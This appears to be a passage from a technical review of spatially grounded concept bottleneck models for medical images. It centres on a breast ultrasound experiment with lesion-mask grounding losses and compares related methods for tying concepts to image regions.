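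Heatmaps can mislead partly because of what they measure. *RoentMod* explains that their values usually correspond to a gradient, meaning how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Suppose a score equals the stronger of two signals, 3 from a drain and 2 from a lung edge. A slight change to the lung edge doesn't affect the score, so the gradient there is zero and the map shows only the drain. The map is accurate for small changes, but it doesn't show that the lung edge would still give a score of 2 if someone erased the drain.

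Changing the image gives more direct evidence, but the change has to be realistic. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* notes that blurring, like a blacked-out patch, can itself disturb a network. *RoentMod* is one of the newer methods that edit X-rays with a generative model. In the drain example, the ideal edit would erase the tube and leave the lung unchanged. If the score for "visible lung edge" then fell from 0.92 to 0.27, the drain would have been raising the score, provided the edit hadn't also blurred the edge.

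Methods for finding shortcuts can also raise false alarms. *ICON decomposition* checks for this by training a network on skin images that never contain a synthetic microscope effect. It then adds the effect to the images used for the audit so that it correlates with the diagnosis. The network can't have learned to use the effect, so any method that reports it as important is responding to the correlation in the audit images rather than to the network.

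## Coarse lesion masks as supervision: the breast ultrasound experiment

Finding misplaced evidence in a trained model is slow, and the tools for it can give misleading results. Tonmoy and colleagues try to prevent the problem during training. Radiologists often outline the lesion in a breast ultrasound image anyway, and that outline shows roughly where each concept should appear.

The spatially grounded concept bottleneck model (SG-CBM) keeps the layout described earlier, with a 14 × 14 map for each of 16 concepts. It differs from a plain CBM only in how it is trained. Once trained, it makes predictions without a lesion outline.

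### The lesions and the 16 concepts

The experiment uses BrEaST, the Polish dataset with 252 lesions. Pawłowska and colleagues report that five radiologists collected the images between 2019 and 2022, on scanners from four manufacturers. The radiologist who collected a scan also outlined the lesion freehand, with a mouse or a tablet pencil, and chose the BI-RADS descriptors. Biopsy confirmed the diagnosis for 197 lesions, and follow-up of more than two years confirmed the other 55. Most lesions are small, with 77% in the size class for tumours up to 2 cm.

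The BrEaST dataset is unusually clean. Pawłowska and colleagues left out images with measurement marks or pictograms and cropped away the text at the sides. This is good practice, but it also removes several of the shortcuts that lesion masks might protect against, so an experiment on BrEaST can't show whether masks protect against them.

Tonmoy and colleagues name the groups of concepts but don't list all 16. The descriptors in the dataset add up to exactly that number if "combined" posterior features count as both shadowing and enhancement, so the list is probably this one:

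| Group | Concepts, with number of lesions | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Irregular 140, oval 97, round 15 | Lesion |
| Margin | Circumscribed 115, indistinct 115, angular 42, microlobulated 36, spiculated 33 | Lesion |
| Echo pattern | Hypoechoic 148, heterogeneous 57, anechoic 15, isoechoic 12, complex cystic and solid 11, hyperechoic 9 | Lesion |
| Posterior features | Shadowing 50, enhancement 36, both 7 | Posterior band |

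A lesion can have several margin descriptors but only one shape and one echo pattern. An image contains fewer than four of the 16 concepts on average, which matters for the losses.

The list omits orientation, which Pawłowska and colleagues did not label because it can be determined from the mask. The bottleneck therefore lacks a sign that was more strongly associated with cancer than irregular shape was in the Duke study.

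### Two zones from one outline

Tonmoy and colleagues derive two zones from each mask. The lesion zone is the mask enlarged by two pixels on every side, and it serves all the concepts for shape, margin and echo pattern. The posterior band serves shadowing and enhancement. In each image column that contains part of the lesion, the band starts one pixel below the lesion's lowest pixel and extends downwards by

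H = min(50, max(10, h)) pixels,

where h is the height of the lesion. A lesion 30 pixels high gets a band of 30 pixels, and one 80 pixels high gets a band of 50. The band follows the lower edge of the lesion and is exactly as wide as the lesion.

They chose a band instead of everything below the lesion because deeper tissue contains unrelated structures. They acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic that ignores the physics of ultrasound. The rule also assumes that the band is informative for every lesion, although 159 of the 252 have no posterior feature.

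Both zones then have to shrink from 224 × 224 pixels to the concept map's 14 × 14 grid, where each cell spans 16 pixels. A 10-pixel band is thinner than a cell, so it could disappear or grow to a full row, depending on the resizing method, which Tonmoy and colleagues don't specify. This should be rare, because only a lesion up to 10 pixels high gets a band that thin. On an image showing 4 cm of tissue, 10 pixels is less than 2 mm.

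Rounding affects ordinary lesions too. A lesion 40 pixels high covers only about two and a half rows, so many of its cells also contain surrounding tissue. A cell on the lower edge may belong to both zones, and the lesion's border then counts as a correct place for shadowing.

The lesion zone is also the same for 14 quite different concepts, so nothing in the supervision requires the map for "spiculated margin" to peak on the border or the map for "heterogeneous" to peak inside. A model can sometimes make that distinction. In two example lesions, Zhong and colleagues found that their model's attention for "indistinct" gathered around the blurred edges, while its attention for "heterogeneous" and "hypoechoic" lay mainly in the interior.

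### The grounding losses

A sigmoid first turns every value in a concept map into an activation A between 0 and 1. For concept k, let μ_in be the average activation of the cells inside its zone and μ_out the average outside. The separation loss for that concept is

max(0, 0.10 − (μ_in − μ_out)).

This loss term is zero once the average activation inside the zone exceeds the average outside by at least 0.10, so the whole zone doesn't have to be active. In a zone of 20 cells, two cells at full activation are enough if everything else is at zero. A map can therefore, in principle, highlight only the spiculated part of a border.

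The mass loss is the share of the total activation that falls outside the zone:

1 − (Σ A inside the zone) / (Σ A over the whole map).

Tonmoy and colleagues add the two losses with equal weight, average them over the concepts in each zone, and weight each zone's average by its number of concepts. With 14 lesion concepts and two posterior ones, the weights are 14/16 and 2/16, so the result is a plain average over all 16. Weighting the zones equally would have given each posterior concept seven times the influence of a lesion concept.

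The full training objective is

L = L_concept + L_diagnosis + 2 · L_grounding.

L_concept is a weighted cross-entropy, and L_diagnosis is a focal loss, a cross-entropy that gives less weight to cases the model already classifies confidently and correctly. For the first ten passes through the data, training updates only the concept layer and the classifier. For the next 100, it updates the whole network and adds the grounding loss. Because training is joint, the diagnosis loss can still influence the concept scores, as it did on the knee X-rays. The grounding loss only constrains where the activation appears.

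The mass loss has a precedent outside medicine. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers of everyday photographs with the Energy loss. Like the mass loss, it rewards the share of activation inside a marked region, in this case a box drawn around an object. They applied it to saliency maps, whereas SG-CBM applies it directly to the concept maps. They also applied it only to objects present in the photograph.

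### A worked example

Suppose a lesion zone covers 20 of the 196 cells, and every cell inside has one activation and every cell outside has another.

| Activation inside | Activation outside | Separation loss | Share inside the zone | Mass loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 | 87% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 92% | 0.08 |

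In the second row, the lesion is three times as active as its surroundings and the separation loss is zero. Yet only about a quarter of the total activation lies in the zone, because the 20 cells inside contribute 20 × 0.6 = 12 and the 176 cells outside contribute 176 × 0.2 = 35.2.

Raising the activation in the lesion helps little, as the third row shows. Lowering the activation outside to 0.01 cuts the outside contribution to 1.76 and raises the share inside to 12/13.76, or 87%. The mass loss therefore works mainly by reducing activation in the rest of the map. Because it depends only on a ratio, the mass loss alone would permit a map that was almost zero everywhere. The separation loss prevents this by requiring some activation in the zone.

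Pooling averages the 49 highest cells, but the zone has only 20, so at least 29 of the pooled cells lie outside it. The model averages the values before the sigmoid, where an activation of 0.01 corresponds to −4.6. If the 29 outside cells have that value, the 20 inside must average about 10 to reach a pooled score of 1.4, which gives a concept probability of 0.80. The network can do that without raising the grounding loss, since the sigmoid of 10 is practically 1.

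If something elsewhere in the image raised those 29 outside cells from 0.01 to 0.10, the change would hardly show on a heatmap, and 82% of the activation would still lie in the zone. But the pooled score would rise from 1.4 to 2.8, and the concept probability from 0.80 to 0.94. The losses restrict the visible activation outside the zone more tightly than its effect on the score. Pooling only as many cells as the zone contains would reduce this problem, but the model would then need the lesion's size to make a prediction.

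### Maps for concepts that are absent

As printed, the losses average over every concept in every image, present or not. A typical lesion has fewer than four of the concepts, so about three quarters of the maps shaped by the losses are for absent concepts. For an oval, circumscribed lump with nothing unusual beneath it, the model still has to produce a "spiculated margin" map that is active on the lump and a "shadowing" map that is active underneath.

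This can coexist with the concept loss, even though that loss requires a low score for an absent concept. With the activations in the last row of the table, the pooled score is about −5.0 and the concept probability is 0.007, so the model correctly predicts that the concept is absent, but the map is still concentrated on the lesion. If the software rescales each map to the full range of colours before displaying it, as heatmap tools often do, the absent concept will look as well located as a present one.

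A network could satisfy these losses by learning to find the lesion and using the same pattern in all 14 lesion maps, only brighter for present concepts than for absent ones. The losses neither require nor discourage this solution.

Restricting the grounding loss to present concepts, as Rao and colleagues do with their objects, would leave the maps of absent concepts unconstrained. But when the model wrongly detects an absent concept, a clinician would especially want to know what it was responding to. A better rule might be to penalise activation outside the zone for every concept but require activation inside only when the concept is present. The code may do something like this even though the printed formula doesn't show it.

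### What changed in the results

Tonmoy and colleagues divided the data into five folds, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each fold had been the test set once. They compared SG-CBM with a plain CBM trained without the grounding loss, and with the same backbone, EfficientNet-B2, used as an ordinary classifier without concepts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five folds.

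| Measure | Ordinary classifier | Plain CBM | SG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 0.751 ± 0.064 | 0.746 ± 0.030 | 0.802 ± 0.034 |
| Diagnostic AUROC | 0.874 ± 0.023 | 0.869 ± 0.040 | 0.892 ± 0.012 |
| Concept AUROC | – | 0.741 ± 0.037 | 0.771 ± 0.023 |
| Energy in zone, lesion | – | 0.149 ± 0.023 | 0.815 ± 0.071 |
| Energy in zone, posterior | – | 0.099 ± 0.020 | 0.585 ± 0.165 |
| Peak in zone, lesion | – | 0.211 ± 0.043 | 0.915 ± 0.046 |
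| Peak in zone, posterior | – | 0.091 ± 0.011 | 0.661 ± 0.178 |
| Top-5% overlap, lesion | – | 0.171 ± 0.029 | 0.689 ± 0.052 |
| Top-5% overlap, posterior | – | 0.096 ± 0.017 | 0.567 ± 0.103 |

"Energy in zone" is the share of activation inside the zone, so it equals one minus the mass loss. "Peak in zone" is how often the most active cell falls inside the zone. "Top-5% overlap" is the fraction of the most active 5% of cells that fall inside it. On a 14 × 14 grid, that 5% is about ten cells, so a lesion whose zone covers only five cells can't score above 0.5, even with a perfect map. This limit may be why top-5% overlap is lower than the other two measures for SG-CBM.

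The change in location is far too large to be chance, but the training directly rewarded it, since the main measure and the mass loss are the same quantity. Still, the model had not seen the test images or their masks, so it must have learned to find lesions to put 81.5% of its activation on them. These measures don't show whether its scores now depend on the lesion, and Tonmoy and colleagues caution that predefined zones may bias the evaluation.

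It is harder to tell how bad the plain CBM was. A map with equal activation everywhere scores the fraction of the grid that the zone covers, and Tonmoy and colleagues don't report that fraction. On an image showing 4 × 4 cm of tissue, an oval lesion measuring 15 × 10 mm covers 7% of the area, and one measuring 30 × 20 mm covers 29%. With a mixture of such lesions, the plain model's 0.149 could be close to the score of an evenly spread map, in which case its maps were uninformative about location. If the lesions cover much less of the image, the plain model already had some preference for them. Measuring the masks in the dataset would settle this.

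The posterior maps improved less, and results varied widely between folds. About a third of their peaks still missed the band. Possible reasons are that there are fewer training examples, the two posterior concepts carry only an eighth of the weight in the grounding loss, and a fixed band may often mark the wrong place. Tonmoy and colleagues also note that posterior features aren't present or easy to see in every cancer.

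### Did the diagnosis improve?

Tonmoy and colleagues report that grounding improved diagnosis, concept prediction and localisation. They suggest that it regularises the concepts, keeping the network from fitting accidental patterns, and discourages reliance on background artefacts. The evidence that grounding improves diagnosis is much weaker than the evidence that it improves localisation.

Each fold contains about 50 lesions, of which about 20 are malignant, so its AUROC is computed from roughly 600 pairs of a malignant and a benign lesion. The gain from 0.869 to 0.892 is about 14 more correctly ranked pairs per fold, which a few lesions could produce. If the folds are treated as independent, the gain is about 1.2 times its standard error. The same ratio is about 1.5 for concept AUROC and about 20 for lesion energy. These ratios are rough because the folds share training images. A fold-by-fold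 comparison might be more precise, but Tonmoy and colleagues don't report results for each fold.

The rare concepts make the concept AUROC fragile in a similar way. It weights all 16 concepts equally, and a fold has about two hyperechoic lesions. If one of those lesions moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, that fold's concept AUROC would fall by about 0.03, which is the size of the reported gain.

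The gain in accuracy, from 0.746 to 0.802, looks more substantial, at about 14 more correct diagnoses among the 252 lesions. How convincing it is depends on how many lesions only one of the two models diagnosed correctly. If there were 50, the split would have been 32 to 18, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 15 experiments. If there were 80, it would do so about once in seven.

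Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) took this dependence into account in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, which examined papers from a leading medical imaging conference. They estimated the probability that each paper's best method was not really better than the runner-up. That probability was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and above 30% for 58% of them. The median test set had 500 images, and the typical gain in accuracy was 0.01. SG-CBM's gain is several times larger, but it was measured on half as many images.

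The choice of checkpoint adds to the uncertainty. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and Tonmoy and colleagues kept the one with the highest validation AUROC. They don't describe a separate test set. If they used the same images to choose the checkpoint and to report the results, each of the three models' reported AUROCs is the best of many attempts and therefore too high. The inflation would be largest for the model whose results fluctuated most during training, so it may not cancel out in the comparison.

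SG-CBM's test images all come from the same collection as its training images. Zhong and colleagues tested their model on 14 external datasets with 6,741 patients and reached an AUROC of 0.824. They report that several competing models did well on internal data but considerably worse on the external sets. SG-CBM's 0.892 may also drop on external data, so it shouldn't be read as better than 0.824. The two models also take different inputs, since Zhong and colleagues' model is given BI-RADS descriptors.

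Even a real gain would have more than one possible explanation. SG-CBM was trained on 252 expert outlines that the other two models did not use. An ordinary classifier trained to outline the lesion as a side task might have improved just as much, and Zhong and colleagues found that their model got worse without its outlining component. Another control would apply the grounding loss to the wrong zone, such as the mirror image of the lesion. If diagnosis still improved, the benefit would come from sparser maps rather than anatomy.

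Rao and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that better localization should raise accuracy on a test like this one. Some of their models improved on both, but overall they found a trade-off. They point out that when the test images resemble the training images, misleading background cues still help predict the label, so a model that stops using them loses useful information. Guiding the model toward the object helped when the background changed. In one experiment, every waterbird in the training photographs was on water and every land bird was on land. Guiding the model with boxes on 1% of the training images raised its accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. A comparable test of SG-CBM would use scans from a new hospital, or scans with the measurement marks that BrEaST leaves out.

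### Training with shrunken masks

Outlines drawn in a clinic, or by software, are less precise than those in a curated dataset. To test the effect, Tonmoy and colleagues degraded the training masks by erosion, which strips pixels from the edge of the outlined area. They slid a square window over the mask and kept a pixel only if the whole window around it lay inside the lesion. A 3 × 3 window removes one pixel all round, and an 11 × 11 window removes five. They derived the zones from the smaller masks and trained the model as before, but measured its localisation against zones from the original masks.

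The Dice score measures how well two outlines agree. It is twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas. The table's second column is calculated from the experiment's design. The lesion zone is the mask enlarged by two pixels, so a mild erosion cancels only part of the enlargement.

| Erosion window | Edge of the training zone, relative to the drawn outline | Dice | Diagnostic AUROC | Concept AUROC | Lesion energy | Lesion top-5% overlap | Posterior energy |
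|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 pixels outside | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.771 | 0.815 | 0.689 | 0.585 |
| 3 × 3 | 1 pixel outside | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.768 | 0.876 | 0.646 | 0.690 |
| 5 × 5 | On the outline | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.764 | 0.877 | 0.633 | 0.679 |
| 7 × 7 | 1 pixel inside | 0.798 | 0.869 | 0.767 | 0.879 | 0.597 | 0.673 |
| 9 × 9 | 2 pixels inside | 0.721 | 0.878 | 0.764 | 0.863 | 0.571 | 0.644 |
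| 11 × 11 | 3 pixels inside | 0.643 | 0.856 | 0.751 | 0.841 | 0.552 | 0.574 |

Tonmoy and colleagues see a threshold in these results at a Dice score of about 0.80. They argue that erosion down to that point largely preserves diagnostic performance and improves localisation, because a tighter mask regularises the model more strongly and keeps activation inside the lesion. With the two largest windows, they find that diagnostic performance and localisation both decline because the zones no longer match the anatomy.

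The diagnostic figures don't show that pattern. The lowest AUROC, 0.853, comes from the mildest erosion, while the 9 × 9 window, which is supposed to be past the threshold, has an AUROC of 0.878, as high as that of any other eroded version. Lesion energy is also still higher with the largest window than with no erosion. The evidence for a decline at 11 × 11 is stronger, since concept AUROC and posterior energy both drop there, but a single setting with this much variation between folds can't establish a threshold.

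These results also weaken the claim that grounding improves diagnosis. Moving the edge of the training zone by one pixel, a sixteenth of a cell, lowered the diagnostic AUROC by 0.039, more than the 0.023 SG-CBM gained over the plain CBM. One pixel is unlikely to matter that much, so results probably vary this much between training runs. The five eroded versions average a diagnostic AUROC of 0.867, practically the same as the plain CBM's 0.869. The gain in concept AUROC is more consistent, since all five versions stayed above the plain model's 0.741. If grounding does improve prediction, it more likely helps with the concepts than with the diagnosis.

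### Why smaller masks could raise the energy score

Geometry alone, without any regularisation, could explain the improvement in lesion energy. Erosion shrinks the training zone, which then lies inside the unchanged zone used for measurement. A model trained to target the smaller zone with the same precision as before will therefore miss the larger one less often.

Suppose a lesion covers 4 × 5 cells, and a model trained on the full zone produces activations of 0.6 in those 20 cells and 0.2 in the 22 cells around them. The share of its energy inside the lesion is 12/(12 + 4.4), or 73%. A second model, trained on a zone one cell smaller on every side, produces activations of 0.6 in the remaining 2 × 3 cells and 0.2 in the 14 cells around them. All of its energy falls inside the original lesion, so its share is 100%, although it is no more precise than the first model.

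The top-5% overlap supports this account. It fell at every step, from 0.689 to 0.552, as expected if the maps were contracting. Once a map has fewer than ten bright cells, the rest of its top ten come from the faint background and can lie anywhere. If tighter masks had only improved the location of the evidence, the overlap should have risen with the energy.

The geometric account doesn't explain all of the results. It predicts that energy should keep rising as the masks shrink, but nearly all of the rise came with the first pixel of erosion. The real erosion, at most five pixels per side or a third of a cell, is also much smaller than in the example. Random variation between runs could again partly explain the results, because the standard deviation of the lesion energy was between 0.045 and 0.088 across these settings.

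Eroding the mask raises the lower edge of the lesion, so the posterior band moves up with it and the smaller training zone isn't fully inside the original. With the largest window, the band starts five pixels inside the real lesion and can be up to ten pixels shorter. This may be why posterior energy rose at first and then fell back to where it started. Reporting the energy relative to the eroded training zone as well would help to separate a change in precision from a change in target. Training with the original zone and a larger penalty would also help.

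### Errors that erosion does not imitate

The test degrades the masks by a realistic amount. *Evaluation of a Computer-Aided Diagnosis System in the Classification of Lesions* compared outlines of breast lesions drawn by three readers on ultrasound images. The two readers who agreed most had a Jaccard index (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.654, equivalent to a Dice score of 0.79, which is about the same as for the 7 × 7 window. The other pairs agreed less.

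The type of error is less realistic. Each of those readers included tissue that the other had left out, while an eroded mask only removes tissue from the original. Even after being enlarged by two pixels, every lesion zone in the test was smaller than the one in the main experiment. The test therefore never rewarded the model for activation on tissue outside the original zone, except in the small part of the posterior band that moved up into the lesion.

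A mask with the same Dice score can leave out part of the lesion's border. If a square lesion is 50 pixels wide and an equally wide square mask sits 10 pixels too far to the left, the Dice score is 0.80. The training zone then includes a strip of normal tissue on the left and leaves out the right border, where there may be spicules.

Oversized masks are probably less harmful. When Rao and colleagues enlarged their training boxes by up to 50%, models trained with the Energy loss were essentially unaffected, while those trained to fill the whole box got much worse. SG-CBM's mass loss uses the same ratio as the Energy loss, so it may also tolerate loose outlines. But objects in everyday photographs differ clearly from their backgrounds, whereas the tissue just outside a breast lesion includes the posterior shadow that SG-CBM is meant to keep separate.

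The most serious error would be a mask on the wrong structure, such as a harmless cyst beside the tumour, because it would train the model to use the wrong part of the image. This could become a practical problem, since Tonmoy and colleagues suggest that automatic segmentation could eventually supply the outlines, with a radiologist reviewing the uncertain ones. BrEaST has separate masks for other suspicious areas in some images, so researchers could test the effect of this error by swapping the tumour mask with the other mask in a known fraction of those cases.

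## Other ways to tie concepts to image regions

SG-CBM needs an outline of every training lesion, and 14 of its 16 concepts share that outline. Other groups have asked experts to mark fewer images in finer detail, used software to draw the outlines, or used no location labels. Some methods black out the background of the input image, some add a penalty that changes the concept map's activations, and others build a fixed link between concepts and body parts into the architecture. These approaches differ considerably in what a concept score can still depend on.

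### Fine marks on 30 mammograms

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify the margins of breast masses on mammograms. Their first version had high validation accuracy but based its predictions on medically irrelevant parts of the image. More data would have been the usual remedy, but they had only 1,136 images from 484 patients, so a radiologist marked the margin in 30 of them, circling the most prominent features and tracing the rest of the border with a line.

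The network converts a cropped lesion into a 14 × 14 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. It then compares every cell with a set of prototypes learned from training images. Each prototype belongs to one type of margin, such as spiculated or circumscribed. If d is the squared distance between a prototype and a cell, their similarity is

log((d + 1)/(d + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network averages the highest similarities on each map, scores the margin types and predicts malignancy from those scores. It is therefore close to a CBM whose only concepts are margin types.

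On the 30 marked images, an extra loss penalises a prototype for activating outside the radiologist's marks, or for activating anywhere if the lesion's margin type differs from the prototype's. This avoids two weaknesses of SG-CBM's losses. The marks separate the lesion's border from its interior, which a lesion mask doesn't do. SG-CBM's printed losses also reward the map of an absent concept for being active on the lesion, whereas this loss penalises that activity.

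Barnett and colleagues report that the marks improved both performance and explanations, and that the model classified margins at least as accurately as a standard network trained on the same data. In their example of a spiculated lesion, the activation moved from confounding tissue to the relevant part of the image. Fewer than 3% of the images have marks, but the marks describe only margins. A model with 16 concepts would need a separate set of marks for each group of concepts that appears in a different place.

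*Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), a shorter paper on the same system, suggests that a radiologist could decide whether to trust a prediction partly by how plausible its explanation looks. The extra loss makes this check less useful because it penalises implausible maps, so the network will produce fewer of them even if its scores still depend on the wrong tissue.

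### Lesion masks that remove the background

A lesion mask can also remove the background from the image the model receives. Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2023), in *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image and Its Application to Skin Lesion*, trained a segmentation network on HAM10000, a skin dataset with lesion outlines, and used it to outline lesions in two other datasets. They blacked out everything outside the outline before passing the photograph to a model with eight dermoscopic concepts.

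They also added a coherence loss on the concept maps. For a map A and a mask M, the printed formula is

1 − 2 Σ(A · M) / (ΣA · ΣM + ε).

This loss resembles one minus the Dice score, but its denominator is the product of ΣA and ΣM, while Dice uses their sum. The loss therefore equals 1 − 2s/n, where s is the share of activation inside the lesion and n is the lesion's area in cells. Like SG-CBM's mass loss, it rewards a higher s, but it gives more weight to small lesions. A perfectly placed map lowers the loss by 0.4 for a lesion of 5 cells and by only 0.1 for one of 20 cells. The code may use the sum instead.

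The loss formula can't penalise activation for absent concepts, although Patrício and colleagues intend it to do this too. If an absent concept has an empty mask, the loss is 1 for every map. If it has the lesion's mask, the loss rewards activation on the lesion.

The table gives diagnostic accuracy on the Derm7pt dataset, averaged over three runs. The test set has 320 images, so one image is worth about 0.3 points. (On the smaller PH2 test set, one image is worth 4 points.)

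| Backbone | Coherence loss | Full photograph | Automatic mask | Manual mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEResNeXt | No | 80.0% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| SEResNeXt | Yes | 80.4% | 84.1% | 83.0% |
| DenseNet-201 | No | 81.7% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| DenseNet-201 | Yes | 82.0% | 85.7% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-101 | No | 81.8% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Yes | 82.6% | 83.8% | 82.3% |

Automatic masks did at least as well as manual ones in five of the six rows. With the coherence loss, they scored one to two points higher, a difference of about three to seven images. The experiment gives no reason to pay for manual outlines, though it doesn't establish that software outlines skin lesions better than people do. The result may not apply to breast ultrasound, where even expert readers draw quite different borders.

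Removing the background usually improved accuracy, while the coherence loss made little difference. In a separate ablation with a DenseNet backbone, adding only the coherence loss to the diagnosis loss changed accuracy from 85.63% to 85.42%, or two more errors in 960 predictions over three runs. That ablation probably used images with the background already removed, because its result for the full method (85.73%) matches the main experiment's result with automatic masks. If so, the coherence loss had little background activation left to suppress. On full photographs, the coherence loss raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points, or one to three images.

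Neither dataset has expert outlines for individual concepts, so Patrício and colleagues checked localisation by comparing the maps from the three backbones. For the four concepts with results, the average Dice score between maps was 0.78 to 0.91. This agreement doesn't show that the maps are right, because they would also agree if every network highlighted the whole lesion for every concept. A useful control would compare the map for "regular streaks" from one network with the map for "regular dots and globules" from another. If those agreed as well as maps of the same concept do, the maps would contain no information about the individual concepts.

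When they removed the background but left out the coherence loss, their example maps still showed some activation outside the lesion, over uniformly black pixels. Any difference between photographs in the map cells there must have come from the lesion or the outline of the mask, through the cells' receptive fields. A map can therefore peak outside the lesion even when all the evidence comes from the lesion.

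If the background is removed and the mask is fixed, no change to the surrounding skin can alter a concept score, however large the receptive fields are. A penalty on the map can't guarantee this. But the guarantee applies only to the lesion as a whole, so a model could still score streaks from the colour at the centre, or respond to a hair lying across the lesion. The segmentation network also processes the full photograph, so something in the background could still change the shape of the mask. In breast ultrasound, removing the background would delete the posterior shadow and the tissue that a radiologist compares it with.

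### Concept masks from image-level labels

Hou, Xu and Chen (2024), in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, point out that a concept's region is not the same as the lesion. They make a separate mask for each concept without location labels. They first train a classifier to predict the concepts from image-level labels. For each cell of its feature grid, they multiply the features by the classifier's weights for one concept and add up the products. They rescale the resulting map from 0 to 1 and keep the cells above 0.5 as the concept mask.

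One of the diagnostic network's middle layers uses these masks. It first removes the correlations between its channels (whitening), then rotates the features so that each concept lines up with one channel. It finds the rotation using only the features inside each concept's mask. The later layers receive all the channels, including those with no concept attached, so the diagnosis doesn't depend only on the named concepts and the model isn't a CBM.

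Hou and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the region. The figures are AUROCs on Derm7pt.

| Region used to find each concept's direction | Concepts | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 74.79% | 86.96% |
| Blurred spot at the centre | 74.92% | 87.16% |
| Random map | 75.93% | 87.78% |
| Lesion mask | 75.55% | 87.94% |
| Concept map before thresholding | 76.23% | 88.13% |
| Concept mask | 77.40% | 88.60% |

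The concept mask did best, but the random map beat the lesion mask at predicting concepts and was only 0.16 points behind it for diagnosis. Most of the benefit of a lesion mask in this experiment therefore did not depend on the lesion's location. Hou and colleagues suggest that random maps work as data augmentation, in which hiding parts of an image stops a network from relying too heavily on any one of them. SG-CBM's small gain in diagnosis could have a similar cause.

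The concept mask beat the random map by 0.8 points for diagnosis and 1.5 for concepts. This suggests that the mask selects useful features, but doesn't show that those features belong to the named concept. The mask marks whatever helped the first classifier predict the label. If that classifier recognised "irregular streaks" from a ruler, the mask would cover the ruler, and the diagnostic network would align its channel for streaks with rulers. The only evidence of where the masks fall is an example image, with no localisation score.

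### Keypoints and fixed routes

A keypoint is a single dot marking a body part, and it takes less time to make than an outline. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (June 2026) tested how many keypoints are needed to locate concepts on the CUB bird photographs.

The model starts with a pretrained vision transformer, which stays fixed and describes the photograph as a 32 × 32 grid of patches. Twelve part queries, one each for the beak, wing, tail and so on, then search this grid. The score of patch n for part p is

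q_p · k_n / √d + log g_n − ‖φ_n − μ_p‖² / 2σ_p².

The first term measures how well the patch's features k_n match the query q_p, where d is the number of features. In the second term, g_n estimates the probability that the patch lies on the bird. The third term lowers the score as the patch's position φ_n gets further from the part's expected position μ_p. The initial spread σ_p is 5 patches, so a patch 10 patches away gets e⁻², or 14%, of the weight it would otherwise have. A softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the weighted average of the patch features becomes the part's "token".

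A fixed table then assigns each of 293 concepts to one token, so the model can predict "black wing" only from the wing token. The other 19 concepts describe the size and shape of the whole bird and have a separate token. On images with keypoints, an alignment loss moves the centre of each query's attention towards the matching keypoint.

The table shows the effect of the number of annotated images. Pointing accuracy is how often the patch with the most attention lies within one patch of the keypoint. A random patch would do so less than 1% of the time.

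| Training images with keypoints | Pointing accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Training with keypoints on 27 images gave three quarters of the pointing accuracy reached with 5,394. Ramachandram writes that species accuracy stays within a point of the fully supervised baseline even without keypoints, but the table shows a gap of 2.5 points. Adding keypoints for the first 27 images closed most of that gap.

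The first row also shows the limits of a fixed route. Without keypoints, "black wing" is still predicted only from the wing token, but the attention behind the part tokens usually peaks in the wrong place. The fixed route guarantees which token a concept depends on, but not which pixels influence that token. Even a token whose attention lies on the wing can contain information about the beak, because the patches of a vision transformer exchange information before the queries attend to them. The small-patch networks that Saralajew and colleagues tested on birds limit the pixels behind each cell, but they have no fixed link between concepts and parts.

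Good localisation doesn't prevent leakage either. Ramachandram compared joint with sequential training. The joint model had better pointing accuracy (70.8% against 64.2%) and identified more species (89.0% against 77.1%), but its concept scores shared about twice as much information with the species (0.660 against 0.321) and its concept AUROC was slightly lower. Randomly corrupting half of the concepts almost destroyed the sequential model's accuracy but barely affected the joint model, which could still use information in the exact values of the scores. Choosing between the models by localisation score would therefore have favoured the one with more leakage.

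The maps are still useful for diagnosing errors. In one photograph of a warbler, the model attended to the right body parts, but three of the concepts it reported there were wrong, and it had given each a probability of at least 0.97. Someone checking the map could tell that the model had misjudged those parts after locating them correctly.

Ramachandram recommends the method for images of a single object in a fairly standard pose. A knee X-ray fits that description better than a breast ultrasound, where a lump can appear anywhere in the image. For ultrasound, the expected positions would have to be relative to the lesion, with points on its border, at its centre and in the tissue beneath it. Marking those points on 30 scans would be a small job for a radiologist, so the idea would be easy to test.

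### Language models as a source of location

Jeon and colleagues train without spatial labels and get their spatial signal from CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase. They crop the image into patches and use CLIP to score each patch against every concept. These scores determine which concepts' prototypes can represent a patch, and the model learns the prototypes through an extra classification task. The similarity between a prototype and each patch gives a target map. A loss then moves the concept's influence map, calculated from features and gradients much as in Grad-CAM, towards that target.

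One test used Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of skin disease, with points and boxes marking the lesions in a sample of the images. The baselines were a label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, which trains on boxes from an automatic object detector.

| | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Jeon and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
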